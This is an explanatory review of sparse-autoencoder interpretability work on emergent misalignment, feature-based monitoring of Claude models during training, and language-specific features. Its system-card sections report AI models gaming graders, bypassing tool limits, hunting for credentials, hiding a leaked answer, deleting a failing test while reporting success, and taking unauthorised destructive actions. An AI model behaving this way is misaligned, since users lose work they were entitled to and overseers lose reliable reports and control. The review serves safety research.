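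Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful features. The top documents included descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The companies have not published their pre-training data, so these documents came from an open collection of similar web text. The ranking shows what sort of writing activates the features, but not which training documents created the features.

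Training on the documents mostly made the model incoherent rather than misaligned. The highest misalignment rate for tidied-up human documents was 4.6%, in a version of Gemma 3 that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, training Gemma 3 on these produced 10.4% misalignment and just under 10% incoherence.

Some of this misalignment came from rewriting the documents as questions and answers. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for the chosen documents at the same learning rate. The content of the chosen documents therefore accounts for more than half of the effect in Gemma 3 but less than half in Gemma 2, although Vetter and colleagues conclude that content contributes the larger share.

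One proposed interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. On this view, training on a question with a villainous answer teaches the model that the assistant is a villain, while training on a web page about a villain only gives it more text about villains. This would also explain why human-written data had little effect on the toxic persona in GPT-4o. However, unlike the web pages, the new answers are in chat format and were written by a language model. Testing human-written answers in chat format would show which difference matters.

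### Different kinds of misalignment

In OpenAI's "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", Wang and colleagues tested separate kinds of misbehaviour and found that no single feature reproduced the pattern of any fine-tuned model. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, which gets most of the attention, made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Steering with the sarcasm feature (#31) did increase falsehoods.

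The misaligned behaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm features and led to more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice activated the understatement feature instead. The effect therefore seems to involve a mixture of characters and tones that depends on the data. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how these features produce particular behaviours.

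Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. Wang and colleagues selected their top ten features for raising a single misalignment score, which mostly counts malice and illegality, so they could easily have missed a feature that made the model quietly dishonest. They found other features, including one for characters who lie, when they looked for causes of deception in the model trained to cheat on tests.

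Domingues and colleagues also note that rival explanations remain open. Some researchers think the model infers a harmful intention from the training data, and others attribute the effect to properties of the training process. The evidence for each explanation comes from different models and datasets, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against each other under the same conditions.

### What the SAE added

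Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in 2025 without an SAE. They computed a difference-of-means vector from the good and bad answers of a small open model that fine-tuning had misaligned. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them better aligned. Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

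So a simple vector is enough for control alone. Wang and colleagues say SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they report no direct comparison of how well SAE directions and simple vectors steer the model.

The SAE's advantage was in explaining the effect because, as with emotions, it could find distinctions that nobody had labelled in advance. It divided the change into villains, sarcasm, understatement and a weakened assistant, each with its own example texts. Few people would have thought to build a vector for sarcasm. Because the features came from pre-training text, Wang and colleagues could also connect the misbehaviour to characters that GPT-4o had learned to imitate before its assistant training.

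## Deception, guilt and risk features in Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI found its persona features in models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad answers. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a harder test. Anthropic monitored features in this frontier model during training without knowing in advance what would go wrong. It released the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

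The researchers trained their SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Unlike OpenAI's SAE, which was trained on a base model, it can include features that post-training had created by then. The analyses used various early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes that overly aggressive actions are rarer and less severe in the final version.

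### Monitoring features during training

The monitor worked on transcripts of what the model read and wrote during a training task. The researchers started from a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for each concept and used them to find matching features. The researchers then added features that had stood out in earlier investigations.

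The researchers periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if that peak was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed clusters where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a story with a dishonest character. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the worst clusters themselves.

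A threshold of one in a hundred sounds strict, but it applies to each feature separately. With 50 independent features, the share of ordinary transcripts that would trip at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

Real features overlap, which would lower the share. Using the peak also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged, because a feature has more chances to reach a high value in them. A flag is therefore only a reason to read a transcript. The monitor clearly found things worth finding, but Anthropic describes a few episodes out of many and does not report how many flags led to real problems or how many problems the features missed, so the monitor's accuracy is unknown.

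The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor had revealed, but, with good reason, they never used feature activations as a direct training signal. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised harmful features in Llama, misalignment eventually came back through other features. A model trained to keep its deception features inactive might learn to deceive without them, and the monitor would stop working. Fixing the problems the monitor finds could have a similar but much weaker effect.

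### Three flagged episodes

In one episode, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another episode, the model could not complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it found a way to run commands outside them. Features labelled "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active at that point.

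The third episode was almost harmless. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training set-up had left out the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active while the model was considering it.

Anthropic worries that if the model represents the workaround as morally wrong, rewarding such an episode may teach it to do things that it represents as wrong, which could spread to other behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. The feature would then be useful even though the action did no damage, because a person who read only the transcript would probably have approved it. This argument depends on whether the feature's activation means that the model represents the action as wrong.

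### What it means to represent an action as wrong

The monitoring pipeline had to discard cases in which a feature was active because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. So a guilt feature may well respond to guilt in general, whoever feels it. In the file episode, its activation could mean only that the text resembled passages in which people admit to cutting corners. It could also mean that the model had classified its own plan as breaking a rule, or that the feature is part of something that works like reluctance and makes the plan less likely. Steering or ablating the feature could test for reluctance, but the researchers don't describe doing this.

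A different episode gives better evidence that features can track what an action does, not just the words describing it. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a setting that would have removed permission checks. The model acknowledged that the filter was right, then planned a version that left the setting for the user to add later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, though the text mentioned none of them. But another tool, which turns activations into short written summaries, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic sensibly concludes that the features tracked getting around a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong. The same caution should apply to the guilt feature.

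The card also describes a case of cheating. The researchers had told the model not to read certain records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak. It also widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active.

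When the model then reasoned that it had seen the answer unintentionally, features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse, but the explanation was true if the search was an accident. The features may simply respond to excuses, or they may reflect that an accidental leak does not justify using the answer. The best evidence of deception is the reasoning that the model wrote out, and the features add little to it.

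### Amplifying the feature for risky code

Steering gives firmer evidence, though its main result is odd. It concerns a session in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the necessary credentials. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials in places it should not have looked, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

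A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the session and peaked when the model proposed its most invasive step. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method were also active, as was one that responds to words such as "jackpot". Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

Moderately amplifying the risky-code feature strongly reduced the search, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. If the feature caused the behaviour, amplifying it should have made the model search harder. Steering in the opposite direction also reduced the search, but the model did not refuse. It continued the task by ordinary means without considering the invasive step. The researchers saw the same pattern with other features for transgressive actions, at steering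 strengths well below those that made the text incoherent.

Counting only bad actions would make the two interventions look equally good, although one makes the model refuse and the other makes it attempt the task normally. Measuring refusals separately shows this difference. However, the published curves cover only one transcript, and the researchers describe no comparison with random features for this experiment.

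Anthropic's explanation is that a feature for a transgressive action represents both the action and its negative connotation. Amplifying the feature slightly makes the action more salient, so the model is more likely to carry it out. With stronger amplification, the negative connotation activates a "guilt/refusal circuit" that overrides the action. Anthropic also mentions, without showing the data, other settings in which moderate amplification did make a misaligned action more common before refusals took over, as this explanation predicts.

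The evidence for the negative connotation is weak. It rests on the slight overlap, described earlier, between the risky-code feature and unpleasant emotion vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.13). The three nearest vectors are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", none of which is guilt. These emotions would also fit text in which people discuss malicious code, even if they are unrelated to refusing.

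A simpler explanation is that steering may have made an ordinary bug fix look like a request for malicious code, which Claude would refuse without anything resembling guilt. This is possible because the researchers added the feature's direction at every token, including those of the user's request. Yeo and colleagues found a similar route in smaller models, where harm features feed refusal features. Steering only the tokens the model writes would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could also remove the part of the feature's direction that lies along the emotion vectors and steer with the rest. If the model still refused, the emotional component would not be the cause.

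A feature for dangerous actions may be very active just before the model carries one out or just before it declines to, so a higher activation does not always mean a greater risk of bad behaviour. This is another reason people needed to review the monitor's flags.

### Positive emotions and destructive actions

The card's results on emotion come mainly from emotion vectors rather than SAE features. These vectors were computed from stories, as in the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wanted to know why Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that the user had not authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut off real coding sessions just before the destructive step and had the model continue each one many times. The model was less likely to take the step if it first reasoned in a thinking block.

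Anthropic then steered the model with many candidate vectors, and three groups had reliable effects. Vectors for pleasant emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Vectors for unpleasant states such as frustration and paranoia increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions. Persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", computed by comparing activations from models prompted to have different personalities, had the same effect as the unpleasant states. Anthropic suspects that a positive mood pushes the model to act immediately, while a negative one makes it stop and think, much as unhappy people ruminate.

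This seems to conflict with the results for Sonnet 4.5, where adding the "calm" vector made blackmail rarer and adding "desperate" made it more common. It also seems to conflict with another result in the Mythos card, where activation along desperation vectors rose as the model repeatedly failed a test, then dropped once it cheated. One possible explanation is that blackmail and cheating usually need a plan, while carelessly deleting a file doesn't. If so, a mood that discourages deliberation would make careless deletion more likely and might make blackmail and cheating less likely. Whether or not this explanation is right, adding the "calm" vector does not reliably make a model safer.

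The size of the steering effect is harder to interpret because, for each vector, the published comparison subtracts the rate of destructive actions under negative steering from the rate under positive steering. If the unsteered rate were 30%, and adding "peaceful" left it there while subtracting "peaceful" lowered it to 10%, the difference would be 20 percentage points even though adding the vector had no effect. The unsteered rate is especially important because steering with the risky-code feature in either direction reduced the rate of the bad action.

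The researchers also checked activations without steering. Vectors for pleasant emotions were more active before destructive actions than just before the model began to deliberate, while vectors for unpleasant emotions and careful personalities were less active. The same pattern would appear if pleasant emotions preceded all kinds of actions, including harmless ones. Comparing destructive actions with harmless ones would have been a better test of whether the emotions are linked to destructiveness.

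### Changes over post-training

To test whether post-training had caused the misbehaviour, the researchers took transcripts in which the post-trained model had acted badly, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly considerably more often than the base model, but it engaged in deception and destructive actions slightly less often.

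Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the text before the cut may already contain subtle misbehaviour for the base model to imitate. The comparison also uses transcripts chosen because a post-trained model misbehaved in them, which could exaggerate the increases.

Features did little to explain these changes. The researchers found no clear relation between how much a feature's activation changed over post-training and how strongly steering with it affected behaviour. OpenAI had found much the same in GPT-4o. The causal effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, which is more worrying for monitoring. A feature that promoted cheating in one snapshot might do something else in a later one, even if the same texts still activated it. Labels and steering results therefore need rechecking as training continues.

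Sometimes a plain text search worked better. The researchers searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour, and traced some of that behaviour to examples that had rewarded something very similar. Anthropic infers that these examples caused some of the misbehaviour, rather than a change in any general internal mechanism.

### Evaluation awareness and activation verbalizers

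The card's best-known internal measurement is that Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns. This figure came mostly from an activation verbalizer, the tool behind the written summaries mentioned earlier, and not from SAE features. To make the verbalizer, the researchers trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to take the activation at a single token and describe it in ordinary language. A summary might describe the situation as a simulated safety test.

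The figure covers simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers excluded those whose set-up mentioned evaluation or monitoring, and had a model grade both the remaining responses and the verbalizer's summaries. Evaluation awareness appeared in 7.6% of turns, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of it. In most of the turns that showed it, the model's visible text did not mention a test. As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found signs in only seven (about 0.3%). This suggests that the verbalizer was not reporting tests regardless of context, although the real sessions were also less dramatic.

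Anthropic warns that a verbalizer can make up details, and gives more weight to a concept that recurs over many tokens. A difference-of-means vector for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's summaries, so the two methods give different results in many individual cases. The 7.6% figure would probably change with another tool.

The SAE seems to have missed the model's awareness of a grader in at least one case. The model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It broke another test, deleted the file containing it and reported success. It never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's summaries referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens. The SAE had an active feature for self-aware rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the relevant feature.

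That is plausible, but the prompt included the fact that most of the model's reward would come from fixing the tests. The verbalizer may have picked up this fact from the activations without the model using it to decide anything, and nobody tested whether it affected the deletion.

A separate experiment did test the effects of evaluation awareness, again without SAE features, by subtracting contrastive vectors for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned tests less often and became moderately more willing to help with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10. Random vectors had smaller effects or none. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to have made this early version look somewhat safer than it was, mainly in how it handled harmful requests.

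### Later system cards

Anthropic's published analyses have since moved from features towards written descriptions. By July 2026, when it released the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic was using a pipeline in which Claude investigates a transcript with a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes training Claude to explain its own activations, much like the earlier verbalizer. The autoencoder produces text instead of a list of active features, so the investigator can read about a concept that isn't in any feature dictionary.

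The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses the same pipeline. Its white-box section, which covers the model's internals, reports no SAE features. Anthropic gave the investigator transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. This reverses the order used for Mythos Preview, where features flagged the transcripts. As a result, bad behaviour that looks normal from the outside is less likely to reach the investigator.

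The written descriptions can be much more specific than a feature label. In one chat, the model had no way to run code but reported that its new strategy for a computer game won "in my runs". The autoencoder's text at those words described the model as inventing an experiment it had never run. A feature for fabrication could not have supplied that detail. But anyone who noticed that the chat had no tools for running code could have caught the falsehood without looking inside the model.

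One group of findings in the September card, titled "Awareness of wrongdoing", covers cases in which the model does something it internally represents as wrong but describes as routine. These findings are ambiguous in the same way as the guilt feature, because a sentence about wrongdoing could describe the subject of the text, the model's classification of its own action, or something that influences what it does next. Anthropic did not consider any of the groups a sign of significant misalignment.

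Anthropic announced the next versions on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three days later, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined the white-box scores in their system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model rates evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to something the model does. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

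The 43% can't be compared with the earlier 7.6%, which counted single turns and required no link to an action. cheema's main complaint is that the new card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because a judge's view that a reading is connected to a choice is still an interpretation. Repeating April's steering experiment on Mythos 5.2 would show whether the model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested.

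## Features that respond to one language

It is much easier to tell whether a text is in French than whether a model is being deceptive. Many sentences have translations, so researchers can change the language while keeping the content the same. Contrastive selection should therefore work better for language than for emotion or refusal.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language-specific features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the public SAEs for the residual stream. Their text came from Flores-200, a collection of English sentences translated into 200 languages. They used ten of these languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai and Arabic.

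### The monolinguality score

For each feature $s$ and language $L$, Deng and colleagues compute a score:

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation over all tokens in language $L$, and $\gamma_s^L$ is the average of its means in the other languages. The features with the highest scores in a layer count as specific to $L$. The table shows three invented features and their mean activations in four languages.

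| Feature | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | Score for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.67 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Feature A is the kind the method is meant to find. Feature C is active only on French, but it ranks last because its activation is weak. Feature B ranks above C even though it is almost as active on Spanish as on French, because the zeros for Japanese and Korean lower its average across the other languages. Adding six more languages in which B was inactive would raise its French score to 4.56. A high score therefore means that a feature is much more active on French than its average across the other languages, but it could easily be active on one closely related language too.

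With 100 sentences per language, one feature usually scored far higher than the others in its layer. In some languages the second-highest feature also scored high. One clear example of a language-specific feature is feature 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, which is highly active on Chinese and barely active on the other languages.

Translations make a cleaner contrast than the texts in the emotion and refusal studies, which also differed in subject. Examples of reasoning also tend to differ from other text in subject, as well as in format. The French and Korean versions of a Flores sentence about a museum are also about a museum, so a museum feature will mostly cancel out. But translation changes the alphabet, the spelling and the most common words, so a feature for any of these can still get a high score.

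Deng and colleagues report only non-English results after this step, on the grounds that English is the main language of most models and often behaves differently.

### Spanish openings and foreign nouns

A feature that only recognised Spanish words would pass the selection. To check for this, Deng and colleagues used code-switching, the mixing of languages within a text. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, all ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then measured the features' activations at the noun, with and without the words before it.

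When French and Korean nouns followed Spanish text, the Spanish feature was more active on them than when they stood alone, though still less active than on Spanish nouns. The French and Korean features became less active on nouns in their own languages. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

Since the noun is the same in both conditions, the feature can't be responding to its spelling alone. It could be tracking the language of the passage, as Deng and colleagues conclude, or predicting that the next word will be Spanish. The same ambiguity applies to the fear features that might only predict the word "fear". Five sentences per language is also a small sample.

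### Ablating French features

To test whether the models use these features, Deng and colleagues applied directional ablation to the top two features for each language, one layer at a time. The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on other text, though the increase varied greatly between layers.

This result follows partly from how the direction was selected, because ablating a direction chosen for being strong in French will usually remove little from Korean text. But the ablation also shows that French predictions get worse without the direction, which the score alone does not show. Removing an equally large component in a random direction would show how much of that effect is general damage.

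In some layers, removing both French features together hurt performance on French text more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was roughly equal to that sum. A likely reason is that the features are redundant, since either one may be enough to mark the text as French.

In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, however, the second French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features, like the invented feature B. Removing French features noticeably raised the loss on Spanish in some layers but had almost no effect on Japanese. A feature shared by French and Spanish may well represent something common to Romance languages, and measuring its activation on Portuguese would help test this.

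### Features as gates for steering

Deng and colleagues also used the features to help change the language a model writes in. They steer the model with a difference-of-means vector between two languages and use the features to determine where to add it. To move a model from French to Japanese, for example, they add the vector only at tokens where the top two French features are active. Once the model is writing Japanese, those features should no longer be active, so the steering should stop.

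In the main test, the model had to continue a text in a different language, and a separate classifier checked whether it had. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, the gated method, applied to three consecutive layers, succeeded more often than a plain vector applied to one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gated method raised the success rate for Spanish from 85.7% to 97.0% but lowered it for Thai from 88.4% to 78.0%. The loss on other languages was lower with the gate in 25 of the 27 combinations.

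The two methods changed different numbers of layers, so the comparison does not isolate the gate's effect. Deng and colleagues did this because the plain vector performed worse when they added it to more layers. The gate only needs to detect the current language, so an ordinary language classifier might work as well as an SAE feature.

### Selection by frequency

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) select features by how often they are active instead of how strongly. Their method, SAE-LAPE, adapts an earlier one for finding language-specific neurons. It rescales a feature's rates of activity in the different languages to sum to 1 and computes their entropy, which the six-emotion study also used to measure selectivity. Low entropy means the activity is concentrated in few languages. The feature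 must also be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in some language. It is then assigned to every language where its rate of activity is at least half its highest rate, and only features assigned to a single language count as language-specific.

A feature active on 60% of French tokens and 48% of Spanish tokens would therefore count as shared, which improves on the treatment of feature B. If it were active on only 28% of Spanish tokens, it would count as French.

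Andrylie and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.2 1B, using 15 languages and SAEs trained on the output of each MLP block. Of about two million features, 540 qualified as specific to one language. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, as were features shared by up to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers, which fits the view that models process content in a form common to all languages before converting it into a particular one.

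Adding the language-specific features to the activations made Llama more likely to write in the chosen language, even with no prompt. When it wrote code, it could put the comments in the chosen language and keep the keywords in English. Stronger steering changed the language more often but also produced more incoherent text. Andrylie and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chou and colleagues in which steering with sparse features controlled the output language and the effect varied by layer.

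### Language identification

The same features can identify the language of a text. The classifier counts how often each language's features are active across all tokens and layers, then picks the language with the highest count. Andrylie and colleagues compared it with a similar classifier based on neurons and with fastText, a small, fast text classifier that does not use a language model. With Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE classifier came slightly below fastText and far above the neurons. The results for Gemma 2 were less even:

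| Texts identified correctly | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, all 15 languages | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Neurons, all 15 languages | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| fastText, all 15 languages | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| SAE features, English only | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| fastText, English only | 100% | 100% |

Almost all of the gap between the SAE features and fastText comes from English. On the other 14 languages, both correctly identify the language of about 98% of texts. With the 9B model, more than half of the texts that the SAE classifier labels as Turkish are in another language, presumably mostly English.

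English is the hardest language for the classifier, although the models were trained mainly on English. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the SAEs, also trained mostly on English, split it into many narrow features, few of which are active often enough to count as language-specific. Even in Llama, where the classifier does better, one English feature responds to conversation and another to formal prose. A language that is rare in the SAE's training data may instead get one broad feature. The number of "language-specific" features therefore depends partly on how much of each language is in that data.

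The features' good scores elsewhere are weak evidence that they represent a language deeply, because fastText does just as well using only the surface of the text.

### Training against unwanted switches

Multilingual models occasionally slip a Chinese or Russian word into an answer in another language. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) measured the Chinese feature's pre-activation just before models switched to Chinese. The pre-activation is the encoder's value before negative numbers become zero, so it shows changes even while the feature is inactive. In five models, its average rose over the tokens before the first Chinese one.

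Deng and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the Chinese direction in the final layer, at the token just before the switch. This made switches rarer, while subtracting the English direction had little effect. They call this directional ablation, but it is negative steering, because they subtract a chosen amount rather than the activation's whole component along the direction. In the final layer, this may do little more than lower the logits of Chinese tokens. The experiment does not identify what made the model start to switch.

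SASFT moves the intervention into fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s \text{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)\Big]$$

To prevent switches to Chinese, the sum runs over Chinese features, and $x$ comes from text in another language $j$. Here $f_s(x)$ is the pre-activation of feature $s$, and $\alpha_j$ is the feature's average pre-activation in language $j$. If a Chinese feature averages −2 on Thai text but reaches −0.5 at one token, the penalty at that token is 1.5. A threshold of zero would give no penalty there, and it worked less well in most of the tests.

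The next table gives the percentage of answers containing unwanted Chinese after training on 210,000 examples. The reinforcement learning baseline rewards the model for staying in the right language, and the token penalty directly lowers the probability of tokens from the unwanted language.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning | With token penalty | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
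| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

SASFT beat the token penalty in all 30 comparisons, which covered Chinese, Russian and Korean and two training-set sizes, though sometimes by very little. In 23 of them, its rate was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. The largest absolute reduction was for Korean in Gemma 2 2B, from 3.45% to 0.73%. Most multilingual benchmark scores rose or fell by less than three points.

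This is some of the best evidence in the field that an SAE feature can be useful in training, because the token penalty is a serious alternative. The comparison lacks a baseline that applies the feature penalty to a difference-of-means vector for Chinese instead. Longer training would also be worth testing, since the similar penalty in *BLOCK-EM* eventually stopped working.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives the same SASFT figures for the two Qwen3 models, so it does not count as a replication. It adds one case, in which a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the features by their activation on the answer identified a Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. This is a good example of how to debug an answer, but one case can't show how often the method works.

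### Alphabets, common words and countries

Deng and colleagues detected language switches by looking for characters from another writing system. This test would miss a Spanish word in a Portuguese answer, and it cannot distinguish a model that avoids Chinese from one that avoids Chinese characters. The features may also respond to script rather than language. Half of the ten languages in the first study use a non-Latin script, and for Korean or Thai, a feature for the alphabet would look almost the same as a feature for the language. Serbian would be a good test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

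Alphabets cannot fully explain how SAE features distinguish languages. Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French use nearly the same letters, yet the SAE classifier for Gemma 2 2B correctly identified between 94% and nearly 100% of the texts in each. Common words better explain some of these features. In Llama 3.2 1B, an "Italian" feature in layer 14 promotes "di", "del" and "della", all forms of the word for "of", and a "Spanish" feature in layer 13 promotes "es", "fue" and "era", all forms of "to be". A model needs such features to write Italian or Spanish, but each covers only a small part of the language.

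Other features seem to be partly about a country. Two "Korean" features are active in nearly every Korean text that Andrylie and colleagues tested, but they also respond strongly to passages in other languages, including English and Vietnamese, about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. The automatic labels mention only the king and his alphabet. When a language model used these labels to predict which texts would activate the features, it was right 52% of the time for one feature and 53% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels describe the strongest activations but miss almost all the weaker ones, and the features were counted as Korean because of those weaker activations.

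The classifier misidentified the language of a German sentence partly because a "Russian" feature responds to names. The feature was active on the name of the chess player Olga Girja in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. German was also at a disadvantage in the count because it had only 13 features to Russian's 26.

Suppressing features in Llama 3.2 1B suggests that some are more specific to one language than others. Andrylie and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Mildly suppressing the Korean features raised perplexity on Korean from about 40 to 143, but by no more than 4 on any other language. Suppressing the Russian features at the same strength raised perplexity by about 5% on both Russian and Korean.

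Stronger suppression did more harm on XWinograd, a test in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Suppressing the Japanese features in all layers cut accuracy on the English questions from 81% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Suppressing the French features had almost no effect, even on the French questions. Most of the damage disappeared when Andrylie and colleagues stopped suppressing features in the first three and last two layers.

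Suppressing Japanese features may have harmed English so badly because of the method used. Andrylie and colleagues subtract a fixed amount of each feature at every token, whether or not the feature is active there. On English text, this pushes the activations away from their normal values instead of removing something Japanese. Zeroing the features only where they are active would test more fairly whether English depends on them.

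## How a model settles on an output language, and what sparse features miss

The features in the last section came from text already in a given language, so they don't show how a model settles on a language before it starts writing. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, study this in translation, mainly using the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They first use activation patching, which needs no SAE, and then test whether SAE features can reproduce the results.

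### One sentence, translated well and badly

Qian and Scherrer took sentences that exist in many languages and looked for ones that Gemma translates well between two languages but badly between two others. For example, it may translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They found 22 such contrasts, each with 60 to 550 sentences. A separate model graded the translations.

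Each prompt contains five worked examples, the sentence to translate, and the name of the target language followed by a colon. The translation starts right after the colon. Qian and Scherrer copied the residual stream at the colon from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time, and let the model generate text. Each intervention changes a single vector, only at the first generation step, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

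A patch that improves the output could have carried the meaning of the sentence, or only something like "write English". To tell these apart, they compared four donors:

- **Matched** is the state from the good run on the same sentence. It is the only donor that can carry that sentence's content.
- **Shuffled** is the state from a good run on a different sentence. If it works as well as the matched donor, content is not responsible.
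- **Mean** is the average over all the good runs, scaled back up to normal length because averaging shrinks vectors. If it works, the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to one donor sentence.
- **Mean difference** is the difference-of-means vector between the good and the bad runs. Qian and Scherrer add it to the bad run's own state instead of overwriting that state. If it works, one linear direction is enough.

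### English, then content, then the exact language

In six of the contrasts, the good run translates into English and the bad run into something else. The table shows how much closer the patched output came to the correct English translation, measured in chrF++ points. chrF++ scores the overlap in characters and words from 0 to 100.

| Donor | Patch at layer 15 | Patch at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
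| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The effect jumps for all four donors together, and the wrong sentence works exactly as well as the right one. The patch at layer 16 therefore switches the output to English but transfers no content. Depending on the contrast, 68–94% of the outputs were in English.

The effect of content appears one layer later, at layer 17. In seven contrasts both runs translate into the same language, so the patch can't help by changing the language. The matched donor improved these translations by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made them 2.4 points worse. The gain is small, but the harm from the shuffled donor is what we would expect if the patch carries content.

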